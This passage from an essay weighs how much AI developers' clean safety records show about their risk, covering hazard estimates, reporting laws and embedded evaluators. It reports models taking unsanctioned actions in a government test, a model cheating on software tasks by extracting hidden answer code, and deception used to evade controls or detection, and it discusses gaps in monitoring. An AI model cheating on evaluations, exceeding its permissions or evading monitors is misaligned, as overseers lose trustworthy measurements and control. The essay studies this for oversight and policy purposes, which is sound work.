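Other developers' records matter if those developers share the rival's risk. Suppose four others train and test their models in the same way as the rival, and each has had one comparable year. If all five developers, including the rival, have clean records, there is a 67% chance that the shared hazard is 2%. If one of the other four had a major accident, that chance is 19%. If each developer's risk is separate, the observer learns nothing about the rival from the others and should keep the estimate at 54%.

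Now suppose that all four years were comparable after all, but the rival had three close calls, each with a 20% chance of becoming a disaster. The chance of getting through all three is 0.8³, or 51%, so the rival had only about an even chance of a clean record. Three such close calls in four years also suggest a hazard of about 15% a year. If close calls are equally dangerous at careful and reckless developers, a developer with a hazard of 2% a year has one about every ten years. Three in four years are therefore about 30 times as likely at a 15% hazard as at a 2% hazard.

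| What the observer knows | Chance that the hazard is 2% | Expected hazard next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 8.5% |
| Four comparable clean years | 64% | 6.7% |
| One comparable clean year | 54% | 8.0% |
| Four comparable clean years with three close calls | 3% | 14.6% |

The last row depends heavily on the 20%. If each close call had only a 2% chance of becoming a disaster, the same three would imply a hazard of 1.5% a year, which would support the lower figure. Counting incidents isn't enough to estimate that chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, but that is only the rate of dangerous events in one kind of test. Estimating the chance that such an event becomes a disaster requires finding out what stopped the damage.

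### Safe methods or weak models

Inspecting a developer's methods can also explain why nothing worse has happened. In August 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what developers intend) to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed this judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They did so before Anthropic gave METR deeper access.

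METR's evaluators agreed that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

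If they are right, Anthropic's record so far is weak evidence that its methods would be safe with a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### Copying the rival

With one comparable clean year, the rival's expected hazard is 8%. A developer whose present method has a 3% hazard would more than double its risk by copying the rival. If a major accident would cost the company $10 billion, the extra 5 percentage points would cost it an average of $500 million a year, not counting harm to others. The developer's hazard could also exceed 8%, because the rival may have experienced staff who catch mistakes that the method lets through.

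The rival's lead in capability may still be real. Customers and independent testers can measure how well its models write code, whatever its accident record. A competitor benefits from working out which practices produced the lead. If better training data put the rival four months ahead and skipping safety tests saved it another two weeks, a competitor can copy the data work and keep its own safety tests.

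However, a measurement of capability can itself depend on misbehavior. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would fail half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A competitor that saw only the highest figure could badly overestimate how far behind it was.

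### Relaxing a rule

A regulator has the further problem that the rival may have earned its clean record while the rule was in force. The record is then evidence about the hazard with the rule in place, and the hazard could be higher without it. Better evidence would come from places or periods without the rule, or from an investigation of what the rule prevents. If the rule turns out to prevent nothing, the regulator can drop it without relying on anyone's clean record.

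She also has to think about all the developers who would benefit. In the example with five developers who share one hazard and have one comparable clean year each, the hazard has a 67% chance of being 2%, but the chance that at least one of them has a major accident next year is still about 25%.

Starting from even odds, she would need 21 comparable clean years to become 95% confident in the lower hazard. Five developers with a shared hazard could provide these in a little over four years, but if their hazards are separate, each needs 21 years. Before then, she could relax the rule for a few low-risk products and learn from them, much as regulators learn about a new airliner while few are flying. This works only if an accident with one of those products would be small enough to recover from.

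### What reporting laws add

Reports of close calls can make a short record much more useful. Suppose the observer knows that the rival had no dangerous events in its one comparable year. If one in five such events becomes a disaster, that year is as informative as five years in which she knows only that there was no disaster, and it raises the chance of the lower hazard from 50% to 67%. But she has to be confident that she would have heard about any close calls.

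California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they must also publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. The law protects employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

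Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but the law's definition of an incident leaves out most close calls. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes loss of control over a model, or tampering with its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not count, since they injured nobody.

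The public can't see the individual reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized and combined information. The summary may show whether serious incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but a competitor couldn't use it to work out the rival's record.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so it alone may not be enough to make a developer report an embarrassing incident. A short deadline also does little about incidents a developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI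 took months to discover many of its 2026 cases.

Audits could help with those. Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law of its kind, requires annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028. An auditor allowed to search a company's logs might find incidents that the company missed, but one who only checks whether the company followed its own written framework wouldn't learn whether the framework was any good.

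### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

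| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, but no customer data, legally privileged information or, usually, details of model architecture | Anthropic can't block a report. It can remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
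| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both say that the evaluators may explain publicly how their work was limited. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI declined, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap in what everyone else can learn, because many of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 involved agents that were still inside the company.

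In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

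A company that chooses what evaluators see is like the salesman who chose which mine to show. How much this matters depends on how the company chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to study misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A run chosen for its size is a much fairer sample than one chosen for its good results, and METR can set its own priorities within that run.

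Anthropic gives METR wider access, but readers still can't check much of what METR saw. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they affected, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

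Earlier reviews gave the companies more power. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR reports that neither company's review changed its conclusions. A veto does little to weaken a single favorable report as evidence, because the company would have allowed that report anyway. The problem is greater when a company commissions several reports and the public sees only those it likes. Evaluators can prevent this by announcing each review before it begins, as Transluce did, so that people notice if no report appears.

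Publication may also take time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it makes a few months without published problems weaker evidence of safety.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges another difficulty, which is that no settled system exists for paying independent evaluators. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it reports that it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

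One evaluator with access to several companies may be more useful for comparing rivals than several evaluators who each see one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The companies agreed to take part, so the report can't show how they compare with developers who would have refused.

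### When the discount is too large

A critic determined to fear the rival can find a reason to dismiss every clean year. She can say that the systems were too weak to cause an accident, or that the company may have hidden one. To guard against this, she should write down her prior, her reasons for discounting, and what would change her mind before she sees the record. Her fear should then shrink as clean years accumulate. Even if she began 90% sure of the 15% hazard, 21 comparable clean years should reduce her confidence in it to 31%.

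If she would have counted an accident in the rival's three early years as a sign of recklessness, then the lack of accidents in those years is some evidence of the lower hazard. If she gives each of those years half weight, the record is worth 2.5 comparable years and the chance of the lower hazard is 59%.

Near misses create a similar temptation. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, since worse tendencies would probably be noticed too. METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Both points are reasonable, but together they could let a critic treat any number of incidents, high or low, as bad news.

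A company can estimate how many incidents its monitors miss by planting known examples of misbehavior and counting how many they catch. Suppose it finds 18 incidents one year and 6 the next. If its monitors caught 90% of the planted examples in both years, the true number probably fell from about 20 to about 7. If the catch rate dropped from 90% to 30%, there were probably about 20 incidents each year. Planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test can overstate how many real incidents the monitors catch. Jurkovic and colleagues recommended that Anthropic have people attack its whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

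Corrections for missing failures can also be too large. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* tests two corrections on a set of hedge funds. Of the 4,066 funds open at the start, only 882 had a full ten-year record. The simpler correction fills in a closed fund's missing returns with the average return of the other funds. The more careful one calculates what would have happened if the investor had moved the money into each available fund in turn.

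| Annual return over ten years | Survivors only | Simple correction | Careful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached by the top 10% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Median | 5.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Level reached by the top 90% | 1.3% | −0.1% | −3.0% |

Both methods give the same median, but the simple one takes 3.4 percentage points off the best funds, while the careful one takes off only 1.5. The simple method also makes the worst results look much better than they were. Including the closed funds can even improve a survivor's rank. In another example, a stock fund that returned 8% a year rose from 64th out of 100 among survivors to 50th when they were included.

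Accidents have removed few AI developers from view, so a large correction for missing failures would be a mistake. Most of the discount should come from differences in exposure and unreported incidents. A discount can also do harm when it leads people to reject something safer than what they have. A city that banned Waymo because Cruise had failed would be assuming that the two companies shared most of their risk, and it could end up with more injuries from human drivers.

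Cautious developers need the same scrutiny as fast ones. If a slow developer released its first comparable model three months ago, its clean record since then raises the probability that its hazard is 2% from 50% to only 51%. It may still deserve more trust than the rival, but only on the basis of evidence about its precautions. A reputation for caution is not enough, because a developer can be careful in some ways and less so in others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first in five of six areas, but it ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests.
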